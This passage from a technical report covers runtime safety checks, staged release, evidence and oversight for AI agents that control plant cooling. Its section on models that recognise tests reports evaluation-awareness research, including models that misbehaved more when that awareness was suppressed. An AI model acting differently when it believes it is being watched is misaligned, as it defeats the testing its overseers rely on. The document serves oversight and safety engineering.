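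A seven-minute simulation would have caught this case, but no fixed length works for every plant, because the point of no return can always lie further ahead. The decision module instead needs a recoverable set, a group of safe states that the plant never leaves while the fallback controller is running. The module lets the agent act only if the next state is also in the set. A plant that starts in the set therefore stays there, whether the agent or the fallback controller is acting. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) attaches the same starting condition to safety filters in general.

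For a cooling loop, the natural fallback is the old rule-based controller. Its years of safe operation don't prove that it can recover from every state the agent might reach, because it may never have let the plant enter some of them. Engineers have to test recovery from those states separately.

A recoverable set can also be stricter than necessary. Miller and colleagues describe a plant in which the agent moves to a state that the fallback controller can't handle, then moves safely back by itself. The agent could repeat this forever without harm, but the rule never allows the first move. They propose using reinforcement learning to find the switching rule. The software receives a reward for using the untrusted controller and a large penalty if the plant becomes unsafe.

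They also calculate how large the penalty has to be. If the largest reward in one step is r, the discount factor is γ and the plant has n possible states, a sufficient penalty is

r / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

A rule's total reward is at most r/(1 − γ). In a plant without randomness, a fixed rule that reaches an unsafe state does so in fewer than n steps, because otherwise it would repeat a safe state and loop forever. Even after discounting over that many steps, the penalty is larger than the total reward, so every unsafe rule scores less than zero. If any safe rule exists, the best-scoring rule is therefore safe.

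The formula is hard to use on a realistic plant. With γ at 0.995, the value Miller and colleagues used, a plant with a million states would need a penalty about 2,180 digits long. They replaced n with the number of steps in a training run, which gives a manageable penalty of about 1,500 times the largest reward for a 400-step run. This smaller penalty does not account for failures after the run ends. The proof also applies to the best possible rule, which training may not find, so the team tested the learned rules and kept only ones that had been safe.

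In the tests, simulated cars and aircraft had to follow a leader without hitting it or any obstacles. The learned rule had no collisions in the 13 main test cases or in 100 randomised runs of each of five scenarios, though with no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. Of the two comparison methods, the one that simulated the next few moments failed in two test cases, and the one that calculated every state the vehicle could reach in those moments failed in one. That last failure is puzzling because it came in the cruise-control scenario, the only one in which the reachable-state method used a true recoverable set. The vehicle may have started outside the set, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

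The learned rule usually let the untrusted controller run for more of the time than the reachable-state method did. In the aircraft scenario, the untrusted controller ran about 89% of the time under the learned rule, compared with 65% under the reachable-state method. The learned rule took under 4 milliseconds to decide, compared with nearly 200 for the reachable-state method. With an obstacle on the ground, though, the learned rule let the untrusted controller run only 53% of the time, compared with 78% under the reachable-state method. Plain simulation, which is less safe, also allowed more use of the untrusted controller than the learned rule did in half of the 12 single-vehicle cases.

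Using the untrusted controller more isn't necessarily better. When the team rewarded the cruise-control software for keeping its place behind the leader, rather than for using the untrusted controller, that controller's use fell from 65% to 6% and the car followed slightly more closely. A cooling operator should therefore reward a switching rule for the energy it saves, not for the hours the agent is in control.

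*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that a learned switching rule consistently outperformed a human-designed one in a flight simulator. The study covered only recovery controllers that never hand control back, such as one that ends the flight. A cooling loop needs to return control to the agent after a recovery, or one brief alarm would permanently end the savings.

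### Several fallback controllers and a real robot

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses several fallback controllers instead of one. Before the system runs, the software divides the possible states into small cells and calculates which cells each fallback controller can recover from under each range of conditions. This took about 100 minutes for one controller setting. During operation, the decision module only has to look up the cells for the conditions it expects. A cooling version could use one set of cells for mild weather and a smaller set for heatwaves, so that heatwave limits wouldn't restrict the agent in mild weather.

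The decision module lets the main controller act if at least one fallback controller could recover from the predicted result. During a recovery, it can change to a faster fallback controller. It returns control to the main controller only when the system is well inside the safe states, which keeps control from passing back and forth at the boundary.

The team tested the design on a small delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They reversed the main controller's steering to imitate a fault. In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety calculation, the module looked only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. The robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 runs, though its largest deviation was 0.98 m.

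The same one-step prediction failed in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, where the deviation reached 3.3 m, and on the real robot, where it reached 11.4 m. A ten-step prediction was enough in the realistic simulation, but on the real robot it allowed three violations when the module could switch between two fallback controllers. Only a 15-step prediction kept every test on the real robot within the limit, with deviations under 0.7 m.

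The mathematics was sound for the model, but the robot behaved differently. Jäger and colleagues found the extra margin by trial, so no proof supports it. In the final test, with a neural network steering along an urban track, they looked 12 steps ahead. The largest deviation in three runs was 0.41 m, not counting the stretches at the start and end, which the team excluded. This result is encouraging, but 12 steps is fewer than the 15 that had worked in every earlier test.

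### Limiting how fast a margin may shrink

A barrier condition corrects an action before the plant needs rescuing. It starts from a margin h, which is positive when the plant is inside its limit and zero at the limit. For a rack with a 27 °C limit, h could be 27 minus the temperature. The condition is

next h ≥ (1 − η) × present h,

where the allowance η is the largest share of the margin that the plant may use up in one step. At 25 °C, the margin is 2 °C. With an allowance of 20%, the next margin must be at least 1.6 °C, so the next temperature may be at most 25.4 °C. The step after that may reach 25.72 °C, and after ten steps the temperature can be no higher than 26.79 °C.

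The temperature can approach 27 °C but never pass it. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives the proof. If at least 80% of the margin remains after each step, at least 0.8ᵏ of the original margin remains after k steps, which is always positive. A smaller allowance keeps the plant further from its limit, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes. The next temperature could be at most 25.1 °C with an allowance of 5%, compared with 27 °C with an allowance of 100%.

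When a request breaks the condition, software usually searches for the closest action that satisfies it. Suppose each 10-point cut in fan speed would warm the air by 0.2 °C over the next step (an invented figure). The agent requests a 30-point cut, which would bring the air to 25.6 °C. The software reduces the cut to 20 points, which brings the air to 25.4 °C, the highest temperature the condition allows, and keeps most of the saving.

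The forecast may be wrong, so the condition needs a further margin for model error. If the true temperature can be up to 0.5 °C above the forecast, the highest permitted forecast falls from 25.4 °C to 24.9 °C. That is below the present temperature, so the software has to raise fan speed by 5 points instead of cutting it by 20.

This adjustment can reduce the operating range by more than the error margin itself. With a 20% allowance and a 0.5 °C error margin, the software lets the forecast temperature stay level only if the rack is at 24.5 °C or cooler. That removes 2.5 °C of the operating range, because the condition applies the margin again at every step. A 100% allowance would remove only 0.5 °C, but it would let the rack heat up much faster. Improving the twin may save more energy than adjusting the allowance.

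*Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) makes the same point in general terms, that guarding against the worst possible model error requires more conservative control. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) set their error margin from prediction errors on data they had not used to fit the model. If an engineer chose a margin that covers 95% of those errors, one in 20 would still be larger, and the share could be higher in weather the data didn't include.

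Kushwaha and Biron tested the method in simulation on a cart that balances a pole and on running robots. The cart tests had no violations, and the controller performed at least as well as one without the check. On the running robots, the check reduced violations in some settings, but the error margins were large and the software often couldn't find an action that met the condition. It then relaxed the condition by the smallest amount that would allow an action. Kushwaha and Biron treat this relaxation as a warning that the guarantee no longer holds. In a data hall, the same thing would happen if the fans were already at full speed and the forecast was still too warm.

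A margin based on temperature alone may be a poor choice for the same reason. If colder water takes six minutes to arrive and the software checks only the next five, nothing it does to the water can affect the result. By the time the margin becomes tight, it is too late for colder water to help. A valid margin has to account for the water temperature, the server load and what the equipment can still do.

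Wang and colleagues describe a way to calculate such a margin, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. For each state, it finds the control strategy that keeps the plant as far from its limit as possible, and records the smallest margin the plant would have under that strategy. If that margin is negative, no strategy can keep the plant within its limit. The method comes closest to finding the largest possible safe set, but it is practical only for systems with few variables and known equations. A data hall with dozens of rack temperatures would need a simplified model or a learned approximation, which would reintroduce model error.

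Researchers disagree about whether the corrections made by barrier conditions are smooth. Wang and colleagues say they are, whereas sudden switches to a fallback controller can produce erratic motion. Jäger and colleagues say that barrier corrections can turn on and off rapidly near the limit and wear out equipment. Both problems can occur, depending on sensor noise and on how the software handles the boundary. Before choosing a check, a cooling operator should count how often it would have changed a fan or chiller command over a month of recorded data.

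### OpenTwin's gate

OpenTwin, the 5G twin with a drift detector, uses its recent forecast errors to estimate how reliable its next forecast is. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues built its gate to check requests from other companies' control software, such as a request to put a lightly used cell to sleep to save electricity. The operator first declares a safe region, which in the main tests required each cell's load to stay at or below 50% and signal quality to stay above a minimum.

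For each request, a fast model forecasts the network's measurements after the action. The gate admits the action only if every outcome within a certain distance of the forecast, called the radius, is safe. Suppose load is the only measurement, with a cap of 80 and a radius of 8%. A forecast of 72 could mean an actual load of up to 77.8, so the gate admits the action. A forecast of 76 could mean a load of up to 82.1, so the gate rejects the action even though the forecast is below the cap.

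With several measurements, the radius limits their weighted average error, so one measurement can be further off if the others are accurate. With two equally weighted measurements and a radius of 8%, the load could be 16% above its forecast if the other measurement matched its own. A forecast load of 72 could then mean an actual load of 83.5, so the gate would refuse the action. An operator can therefore make the gate stricter by adding measurements to the score, without changing any limit.

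After each decision, the gate compares the actual outcome with the forecast and updates the radius q:

new q = max(0, q + s × (miss − α)).

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it didn't, α is the error budget, and s sets how quickly the radius changes. With a budget of 0.10 and an illustrative s of 0.5, a miss raises a radius of 8% to 8.45%, while an outcome inside the range lowers it to 7.95%. One miss raises the radius as much as nine outcomes inside the range lower it, so the radius settles where about one outcome in ten falls outside the range.

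This also limits false approvals, meaning actions that the gate admits and that then take the network outside the safe region. The gate admits an action only if its whole range is safe. An unsafe outcome must therefore lie outside the range, which makes it a miss. Over T decisions, the share of false approvals can't exceed

α + (B + s)/(sT),

where B is the largest error that the gate records. The result doesn't require an accurate forecasting model or stable conditions. If the model is poor, the radius grows and the gate refuses more actions.

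The second term becomes negligible only after many decisions. With s at 0.5 and B at 100%, it takes about 20,100 decisions to fall to one percentage point. That is less than six hours at one decision a second, but 70 days for a cooling agent that acts every five minutes. A larger s shortens this time but makes the radius fluctuate more.

### What the gate admitted and refused

In simulation, the false-approval rate was at most a tenth of the budget, for every budget from 0.05 to 0.30. At a budget of 0.05, the rate in the worst scenario with changing conditions was 0.0016. Without the gate, the energy-saving software took the plant outside the safe region in 34.6% of steps under stable conditions and 11.1% under changing ones.

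The ranges were meant to contain the actual outcome 90% of the time, but did so only 84.3% of the time after conditions changed and 85.2% of the time with bursts of traffic. These runs had 27 to 35 decisions, too few for the radius to grow enough. The gate had already refused the action in at least 69.6% of the steps where the range missed the outcome, so false approvals stayed rare partly because of the gate's caution and not only because of its estimate of the error.

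That caution reduces the energy saved. In 210 pairs of simulated runs with changing conditions and a budget of 0.30, the gate kept about 40% of the saving that a controller with perfect knowledge of each outcome could have achieved. It admitted 47% of the actions that would have been safe. Of the actions it admitted, 92.3% proved safe.

The figure of one in 13 is much higher than the false-approval rates because those rates also count the steps on which the gate refused everything. A gate that admits only one action in 1,000 decisions has a false-approval rate of just 0.1%, even if that action is unsafe. An operator needs to know both the share of all decisions that end in a false approval and the share of admitted actions that are unsafe.

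Zhang, Hossen and colleagues also trained a policy in the twin to put cells to sleep and compared it with a deliberately unsafe one that always chose the busiest cell. At a budget of 0.30, the gate admitted one-fifth of the learned policy's proposals and 0.3% of the unsafe policy's. In a separate trial with other policies, it admitted 26.5% of a safe policy's proposals and 1.9% of an unsafe one's. The gate can clearly detect a blatant mistake. A policy that has learned to exploit an error in the forecasting model would be harder to stop, because its actions would look safe until enough misses had widened the radius.

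The team also tested the gate on real radio equipment, with a fixed radius of 11% and a minimum data rate of 30 megabits per second. The gate approved every action that weakened the signal by up to 30 decibels and refused those that weakened it by 35 and 40. When the team bypassed the gate, the 40-decibel action pushed the data rate below the minimum, while the 35-decibel action left it just above. In this small test, the gate made one unnecessary refusal and no false approvals.

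Each check takes a few millionths of a second because the gate uses simple formulas instead of running the full simulator. For example, when a cell goes to sleep, the model moves all its traffic to the least busy neighbour. A cooling gate would need a similar shortcut to estimate where the heat goes when a fan slows. That shortcut could leave out the warm pocket at the end of a row just as easily as the full twin could.

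### Commands acknowledged but never carried out

Every action check assumes that the plant carries out the commands it accepts. This was sometimes false on the OpenTwin testbed. In the version of the OpenAirInterface 5G software that the team examined, the code that received control commands always reported success but never called the code that would have made the change.

The opposite error also occurred, because two versions of the control protocol interpreted the same byte of the reply differently. A base station could carry out a command while the controller read the reply as a refusal and might then send the command again. Repeating "slow the fans by 10 points" would slow them a second time, so commands should state the final value, as in "set the fans to 60%", which can be repeated without harm.

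The misread reply was one of seven faults that appeared when the team connected equipment and software from different sources. Five of them couldn't have appeared in a system from a single supplier, whose engineers would have built the same assumptions into both ends. Some faults crashed the shared controller, including one that occurred when a base station disconnected. A data centre that combines one company's agent with another's building-management system and a third's chillers could have similar problems.

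Zhang, Hossen and colleagues therefore confirmed each action by checking what the base station's scheduler did. With software from a second developer, srsRAN, the scheduler allocated exactly the capacity the controller requested at every setting they tried. A cooling operator can do the same by reading a fan's measured speed and power use after each command, on a path that doesn't depend on the confirmation message.

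A false confirmation can also corrupt the checks. Suppose OpenTwin's gate forecasts a load of 72 after a neighbouring cell goes to sleep, but the cell confirms the command and stays awake, so the load remains at 50. The gate would record a large forecasting error and widen its radius, although the forecast might have been right had the cell gone to sleep. The consequences could be worse in a Simplex design, because the recoverable set offers no protection if the decision module hands control to the fallback controller and the equipment confirms commands without carrying them out.

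### Where the guarantees stop

The three checks make different promises, and each promise depends on conditions that an operator has to verify.

| Check | What it needs | What it guarantees under those conditions | What happens to a bad request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switching | A fallback controller, a known recoverable set and a start inside it | The plant stays in the recoverable set | The fallback controller takes over |
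| Barrier condition | A valid margin, a limit on forecast error and an action that always meets the condition | The margin never falls below zero | The software changes the request as little as possible |
| OpenTwin's gate | A declared safe region, a forecast and feedback after each decision | Over a long run, false approvals stay within the budget | The gate refuses the request |

The gate offers the weakest guarantee but needs the least knowledge of the plant. For an agent that makes one decision a second, a 5% budget permits 4,320 false approvals a day. Even at the measured rate of 0.0016, there would be 138 a day. A cooling agent that acts every five minutes makes 8,640 decisions in 30 days, so the same 5% budget would permit 432 false approvals. The guarantee doesn't limit how closely together they occur, so all 432 could fall within one 36-hour heatwave.

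An error rate also counts every false approval equally, whether a rack is 0.1 °C too warm for a minute or a chiller freezes and bursts. The operator could declare a separate, stricter safe region for the worst outcomes, but a gate that calibrates its starting radius on n examples can't certify a budget below 1/(n + 1). With the 39 examples in OpenTwin's longer runs, that limit is 2.5%. A budget of one in a million would need 999,999 examples, or about nine and a half years of cooling data at five-minute intervals. Only a physical interlock or a proof about the equipment can give that kind of protection against a rare disaster.

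Simplex switching and barrier conditions avoid this problem because their guarantees cover every step. But those guarantees depend on a model, and as the delivery robot showed, even a correct proof can be far off when the model leaves out wheel slip. An operator should therefore ask for the largest forecasting error in conditions near the limit rather than the average error over a year.

None of the checks works without accurate measurements. Suppose a rack is at 25 °C but its sensor reads 23 °C. With a 20% allowance, the barrier condition lets the reading rise to 23.8 °C, so the rack may reach 25.8 °C instead of 25.4 °C. The rack can eventually approach 29 °C while the check reports that it is still below 27 °C. A decision module using the same sensor would calculate that recovery was still possible. The confidence level in OpenTwin's gate might even rise, because an intruder who makes the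 readings match the forecasts also makes the radius shrink. Each check should use at least one sensor that is independent of the agent and the twin.

Blocking an action can also be dangerous. If the gate finds no acceptable action, OpenTwin leaves the network as it is. This is usually safe when the request was to put a cell to sleep, but it may not be if the cell is already asleep, traffic is rising and the gate blocks a request to wake it because the forecast is uncertain. In a data hall, leaving the fans at night speed when the server load doubles could overheat the racks.

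The software should therefore forecast the result of doing nothing and check it like any other action. If doing nothing also fails the check, the fallback controller should take over, and its basic protective actions, such as raising fan speed, shouldn't need the gate's approval. Those actions need their own limits, because starting every chiller at once could trip the power supply. Engineers can set a starting order in advance and test it on the real equipment with the agent disconnected.

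## Testing, staged release and the evidence for a safety claim

Engineers can test a start-up sequence for chillers in an afternoon because it has only a few steps and they know what should happen at each one. An AI agent will meet far more situations than anyone can test in advance, and dangerous behavior may appear only in rare conditions, such as on the hottest day of the year. Operators therefore release an agent in stages, giving it a little more authority each time and collecting evidence that the previous stage couldn't provide.

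### Six stages of release

The table lists suggested conditions for the cooling loop. An operator should set them before the first stage begins, because withdrawing an agent is harder once the budget includes the savings.

| Stage | Entry condition | What it can show | What it can't show | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Engineers have compared the twin with the plant in the conditions they will test | How the agent handles dangerous situations | Effects that the twin leaves out | A separately built model predicts a broken limit |
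| Hardware in the loop | The agent stays within limits in simulation, even with failed sensors | Delays, lost messages and misread commands | How the real hall warms and cools | A command arrives late or has no effect |
| Shadow mode | The agent passes the hardware tests and has no command route to the plant | How it responds to live telemetry | The results of its own actions | It makes requests that engineers can't explain |
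| Advice to operators | Engineers found its logged requests acceptable in every season of planned use | The effects of accepted advice | What would happen with nobody checking | Operators accept a deliberately bad proposal |
| Limited authority | The fallback controller and interlocks work on the plant, and staff have practised taking over | How the loop behaves within narrow limits | Behaviour outside those limits | An interlock trips, or the action gate refuses more requests than expected |
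| Wider authority | The evidence covers the new limits in hot and cold weather | Savings and faults in ordinary operation | Rare failures | An interlock trips, or the plant or the agent changes |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the plant's real controllers to a simulated plant. The controllers receive simulated temperatures as if from real sensors and send back real commands at normal speed. This test could have caught the base-station software that reported success without carrying out OpenTwin's commands. It would not reveal a pocket of warm air that the twin leaves out, because the hall is still simulated.

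In shadow mode, the agent receives real telemetry, but its decisions are not carried out, so the telemetry never reflects their effects. Suppose it asks to slow the fans by 10 percentage points. The old controller keeps them at full speed, so five minutes later the hall is still cool and the agent makes the same request. After an hour, the log contains 12 requests that each look reasonable but together would have stopped the fans. Engineers can simulate the combined effect of the requests in the twin, but the result then depends again on how accurate the twin is.

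At the advice stage, operators can hide an agent's faults by correcting them. If an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them dangerous, and operators reject 19 of the 20, the plant's record shows one bad outcome where there could have been 20. Whoever decides whether to give the agent more authority therefore has to count the rejected proposals against it. TechTarget notes that human verification remains important while companies can't prove that agents work reliably in production.

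Some projects may have good reason to stay at this stage. Elektroniktidningen describes a system that Umeå University and the utility Umeå Energi are developing to predict boiler leaks at a heat and power plant. Early warning could shorten unplanned stoppages even if the software never controls a valve.

### Why hours in the field are not enough

A long record without failures supports a weaker claim than most people expect. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is

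P(no failures) = e^(−λn).

When the failure rate λ is 3/n per hour, the probability of seeing no failures in n hours is about 5%. An operator who has seen none in that time can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. After a year (8,760 hours) without a failure, the rate could still be three failures a year. The ENEOS column's first 35 days without a manual takeover are consistent with one takeover every 12 days. The 15-day acceptance test in the industrial manifesto could rule out only rates above one failure every five days.

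To show that an agent fails no more than once in 100,000 hours, the operator would need to run it for 300,000 hours (34 years) without a failure. One failure during the trial would raise that to about 474,000 hours (54 years). Running the agent in 34 identical halls would collect 300,000 hours in a year, but the hours would not be independent, because one heatwave or faulty update could affect all the halls at once.

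Most of those hours would also come from easy conditions. Suppose the agent can fail only in very hot weather, and a site has 60 such hours a year (an invented figure). In 34 years it would have 2,040 hot hours, enough to show only that the agent fails no more than once in 680 hot hours. If the climate then warmed and the site had 300 hot hours a year, the agent could fail five times as often, although the agent itself had not changed.

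A twin that runs 1,000 times faster than real time can simulate 300,000 hours in 12.5 days. Those hours are evidence only about failures that the twin can reproduce, in conditions where engineers have checked it against the plant. An operator with 300,000 simulated hours and one year on the plant, all without failure, has good evidence about the failures that the twin can reproduce in those conditions. For failures that the twin leaves out, the operator has only the year on the plant, which is still consistent with a rate of three failures a year.

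Independent protection reduces the evidence needed about the agent. If an interlock fails to respond one time in 1,000, the loop can meet the target of one failure in 100,000 hours even if the agent makes a dangerous mistake every 100 hours. Showing that the agent is at least that good takes 300 hours without a dangerous mistake, as long as those hours include the conditions in which it is most likely to fail. This calculation fails if the same fault can mislead the agent and disable the interlock, so looking for shared faults is more useful than extending the field trial by a year. The operator would still want a much better agent for ordinary service, because a mistake every 100 hours could trip the interlock 88 times a year.

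### Models that recognise tests

Language-model agents add another problem because some models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83 and people had 0.92, where guessing would give 0.5. Both people and models recognised tests more easily when the transcript showed an agent using tools. Newer models may be better at recognising tests.

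A model's ability to recognise a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. In 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal signals connected with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. These tests didn't involve a plant or a digital twin, so they can't show how an AI agent controlling a cooling system would behave. But they give reason to treat good behaviour in a simulated emergency as weaker evidence than bad behaviour in the same emergency.

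A digital twin contains many clues that could reveal to an agent that it is being tested. Simulated sensor readings may be too smooth, and a test schedule might include more chiller failures in a morning than a real data hall has in a decade. In shadow mode the telemetry is realistic, but the fans never respond to the agent's requests. A numerical policy has no concept of a test, but it can still behave differently if the simulated readings are cleaner than the real ones.

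Engineers can check whether an agent behaves differently when told it is in a simulation by giving it the same afternoon of recorded data twice, described once as live and once as simulated. A difference in its requests would be a clear warning. If the requests match, the agent may be consistent, or it may have recognised both runs as tests.

### A safety case for the cooling loop

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose the operator wants to let the agent change the supply-air setpoint by up to two degrees. The main claim might be that this will cause servers to reach 35 °C no more than once in 100,000 hours. An interlock runs the fans at full speed if a rack reaches 30 °C (all these figures are invented). The main claim depends on the five smaller claims in the table.

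| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't exceed its range | A gateway outside the agent rejects every other command | Engineers sent forbidden, expired and malformed commands, and the gateway refused them all | A permitted setpoint may be unsafe when a chiller is out of service |
| The readings show the hottest racks | Sensors cover each row, with a second instrument at the hottest point | A survey with portable thermometers | Staff may have moved servers since the survey |
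| The fallback controller can recover | It returns the hall to a safe temperature from anywhere in the agent's range | Recovery tests on the plant at high server load | The tests took place on a 31 °C day, and the site can reach 38 °C |
| The interlock works if the agent and fallback controller fail | It has its own sensor, logic and connection to the fans | Engineers heated the sensor and measured the fans' response | The interlock and the local controllers share a power supply |
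| Staff can take over | Operators can disconnect the agent and run the hall manually | Two timed drills | Both drills took place during the day, with extra staff present |

The doubts make the case useful, because without them it would be a list of successful tests chosen by people who want the project to go ahead. Each doubt should lead to another test, a tighter limit or a decision to accept the risk, with someone's name beside it. In this example, the shared power supply should come first, because one fault could disable both the interlock and the local controllers. The 38 °C day is easier to handle, because the agent can fall back to only giving advice whenever it is hotter than 31 °C outside.

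Someone who did not build the loop should also try to disprove the safety case, for instance by finding a sequence of permitted setpoints that overheats the hall. The operator should record the date and conditions for which the case applies, because a case written for a half-empty hall in March may not apply to a full one in August. Voas, Mell and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology*, define trust as the probability that intended and actual behaviour match for a fixed context, environment and point in time.

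### Which changes invalidate the evidence

A small change to the control loop can invalidate years of test results while leaving others valid, so the operator needs to know which tests to repeat after each change.

| Change | Evidence that no longer counts | Evidence that usually still counts |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the policy | Tests and field hours for the old policy | Gateway, fallback and interlock tests |
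| Adding or replacing a sensor | Calibration and drift alarms that use the sensor, and tests of any policy that reads it | Tests of equipment that doesn't use it |
| Updating the language model | Tests of its decisions, tool use and resistance to hidden instructions | Gateway and interlock tests, if its permissions stay the same |
| Recalibrating the twin | Simulated results, and action-gate margins based on the old forecasts | Measurements from the plant itself |
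| Adding servers or changing a chiller | The twin's accuracy, the recovery tests and the agent's field record | Command-format tests on unchanged controllers |

Frequent retraining prevents any one policy from building up a long field record. An agent retrained every month runs each policy for only about 730 hours, so even a month without failures is consistent with an average of one failure every ten days. The operator can still use some of the older evidence by requiring each new policy to stay close to the last one and replaying the same difficult cases after every update. But similar behaviour in familiar conditions is weak evidence of how the new policy will behave in a heatwave if neither policy has been exposed to one.

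A language model that runs on a supplier's servers can also change without any action by the operator. The contract should fix the model version and require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it. If the supplier can't promise that, the operator should repeat a short set of tests every day and, if the results change, return the agent to only giving advice.

### What human supervisors can and can't catch

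An operator may have very little time to correct a fault. If a rack is warming by 0.5 °C a minute, an alarm at 25 °C gives the operator four minutes to notice it, decide whether the sensor, the fan or the agent is at fault, and act before the rack passes the 27 °C service limit.

Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control of an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median was about 4.5 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and about 6 seconds for drivers who had been reading, but the slowest response took nearly 26 seconds. These drivers were returning to a familiar task with the road in front of them. A plant operator who has to diagnose the fault first will need longer, and the control loop has to stay safe for as long as the slowest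 operator on shift takes to respond.

People also stop looking for problems that a machine is supposed to find. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that occasionally missed an event. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of those events, compared with 59% for students who had it. The gauges that showed the events were fully reliable and in plain view. Trained operators may do better than students, but the result shows that a person watching an agent is not an independent check in the way a separate sensor is.

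*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help supervisors remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. A warning in a training course would be a weak response. An operator can measure the problem by adding known errors to the agent's advice and counting how many the staff catch, while blocking the resulting commands so that missed errors can't reach the plant. Even if the staff catch all of 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be about 14%.

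Skills can fade as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' manual control had held up fairly well, but many had trouble tracking the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures without automation. Plant operators would need similar mental skills to run a hall after disconnecting an agent.

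Regular manual operation can preserve those skills while giving up little of the energy saving. If the agent saves 4.09% of energy, as in the DCVerse simulation, running the hall without it one day in 30 would reduce the saving by about 0.14 percentage points. Some of those days should be hot, with an experienced operator ready to help, because a quiet spring day gives staff little practice at the decisions they would face in an emergency.

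### Responding to an incident

When an agent behaves dangerously, staff often can't tell at first whether the cause is a bad policy, a broken sensor or an intruder, so their first steps should be safe whichever it is.

They should isolate the agent by blocking its commands at the gateway and revoking its credentials. Closing its window isn't enough, because a scheduled task or a second copy may still be running. They should also block the supplier's remote access. If the agent's computer has had its network connections closed, they should leave it switched on, since its memory may contain evidence that a restart would erase.

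Control then passes to the local controllers, with setpoints chosen for the hottest expected day. Someone has to confirm the handover with instruments that don't depend on the agent's gateway, for example by reading a fan's speed at the machine. If the agent was in the middle of a sequence, such as starting a chiller, the operator has to finish or reverse it.

Next, staff need to preserve the logs before routine deletion or an intruder removes them. These include the raw telemetry, every command and the equipment's actual response, the agent's prompts and tool calls, the versions of the policy and language model, and the twin's parameters at the time. Investigators also need each system's clock error, or they may conclude that a command came after the temperature rise it caused. Copies should go to storage that neither the agent nor the plant's usual accounts can alter.

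Staff should rebuild the twin from trusted files and check it against independent measurements before using it to work out what happened. Voas and colleagues suggest keeping identical copies offline, which would also give investigators a clean version to compare with the altered one.

The cause of a failure determines which release stage the agent returns to. A faulty sensor may require only new hardware tests and a period in shadow mode, while a policy that exploited the twin has to return to simulation. If nobody can find the cause, restarting the agent with the same authority would risk the same failure on a working plant.

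### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that both dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't expect another extension if technical standards are late.

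An agent that only saves energy will probably fall outside the high-risk category. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, defines a safety function by the provider's intended purpose, which must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. One of its recitals excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, the infrastructure rules apply only if a government has designated the organisation using the system as a "critical entity". The same software's classification could therefore differ between data centres.

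The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not one that improves the centre's service quality or predicts network load. It also excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently. This suggests that separate interlocks could help keep the cooling loop's agent out of the high-risk category. A learned action gate might be treated more strictly than the agent it checks if its stated purpose is to prevent damage from overheating.

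The boundary of the high-risk category is still unclear in places. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include anomaly detection that supports decisions about critical grid functions, but exclude anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks. A product could fit both descriptions. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes a second route into the category, for systems whose failure would endanger health, safety or property, whatever their purpose. An AI agent that controls cooling could qualify that way if nothing else prevented a dangerous temperature. The Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026, before the July amendment, so suppliers need to check them against the new definition. Elektroniktidningen's article on the Umeå plant describes all AI there as automatically high-risk, which conflicts with the Commission's examples.

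*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14 also requires human oversight. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. For a cooling agent, this means the local controllers keep running after the agent stops. The Act doesn't set a failure rate or a number of test hours, so a supplier still has to argue that its evidence is sufficient.

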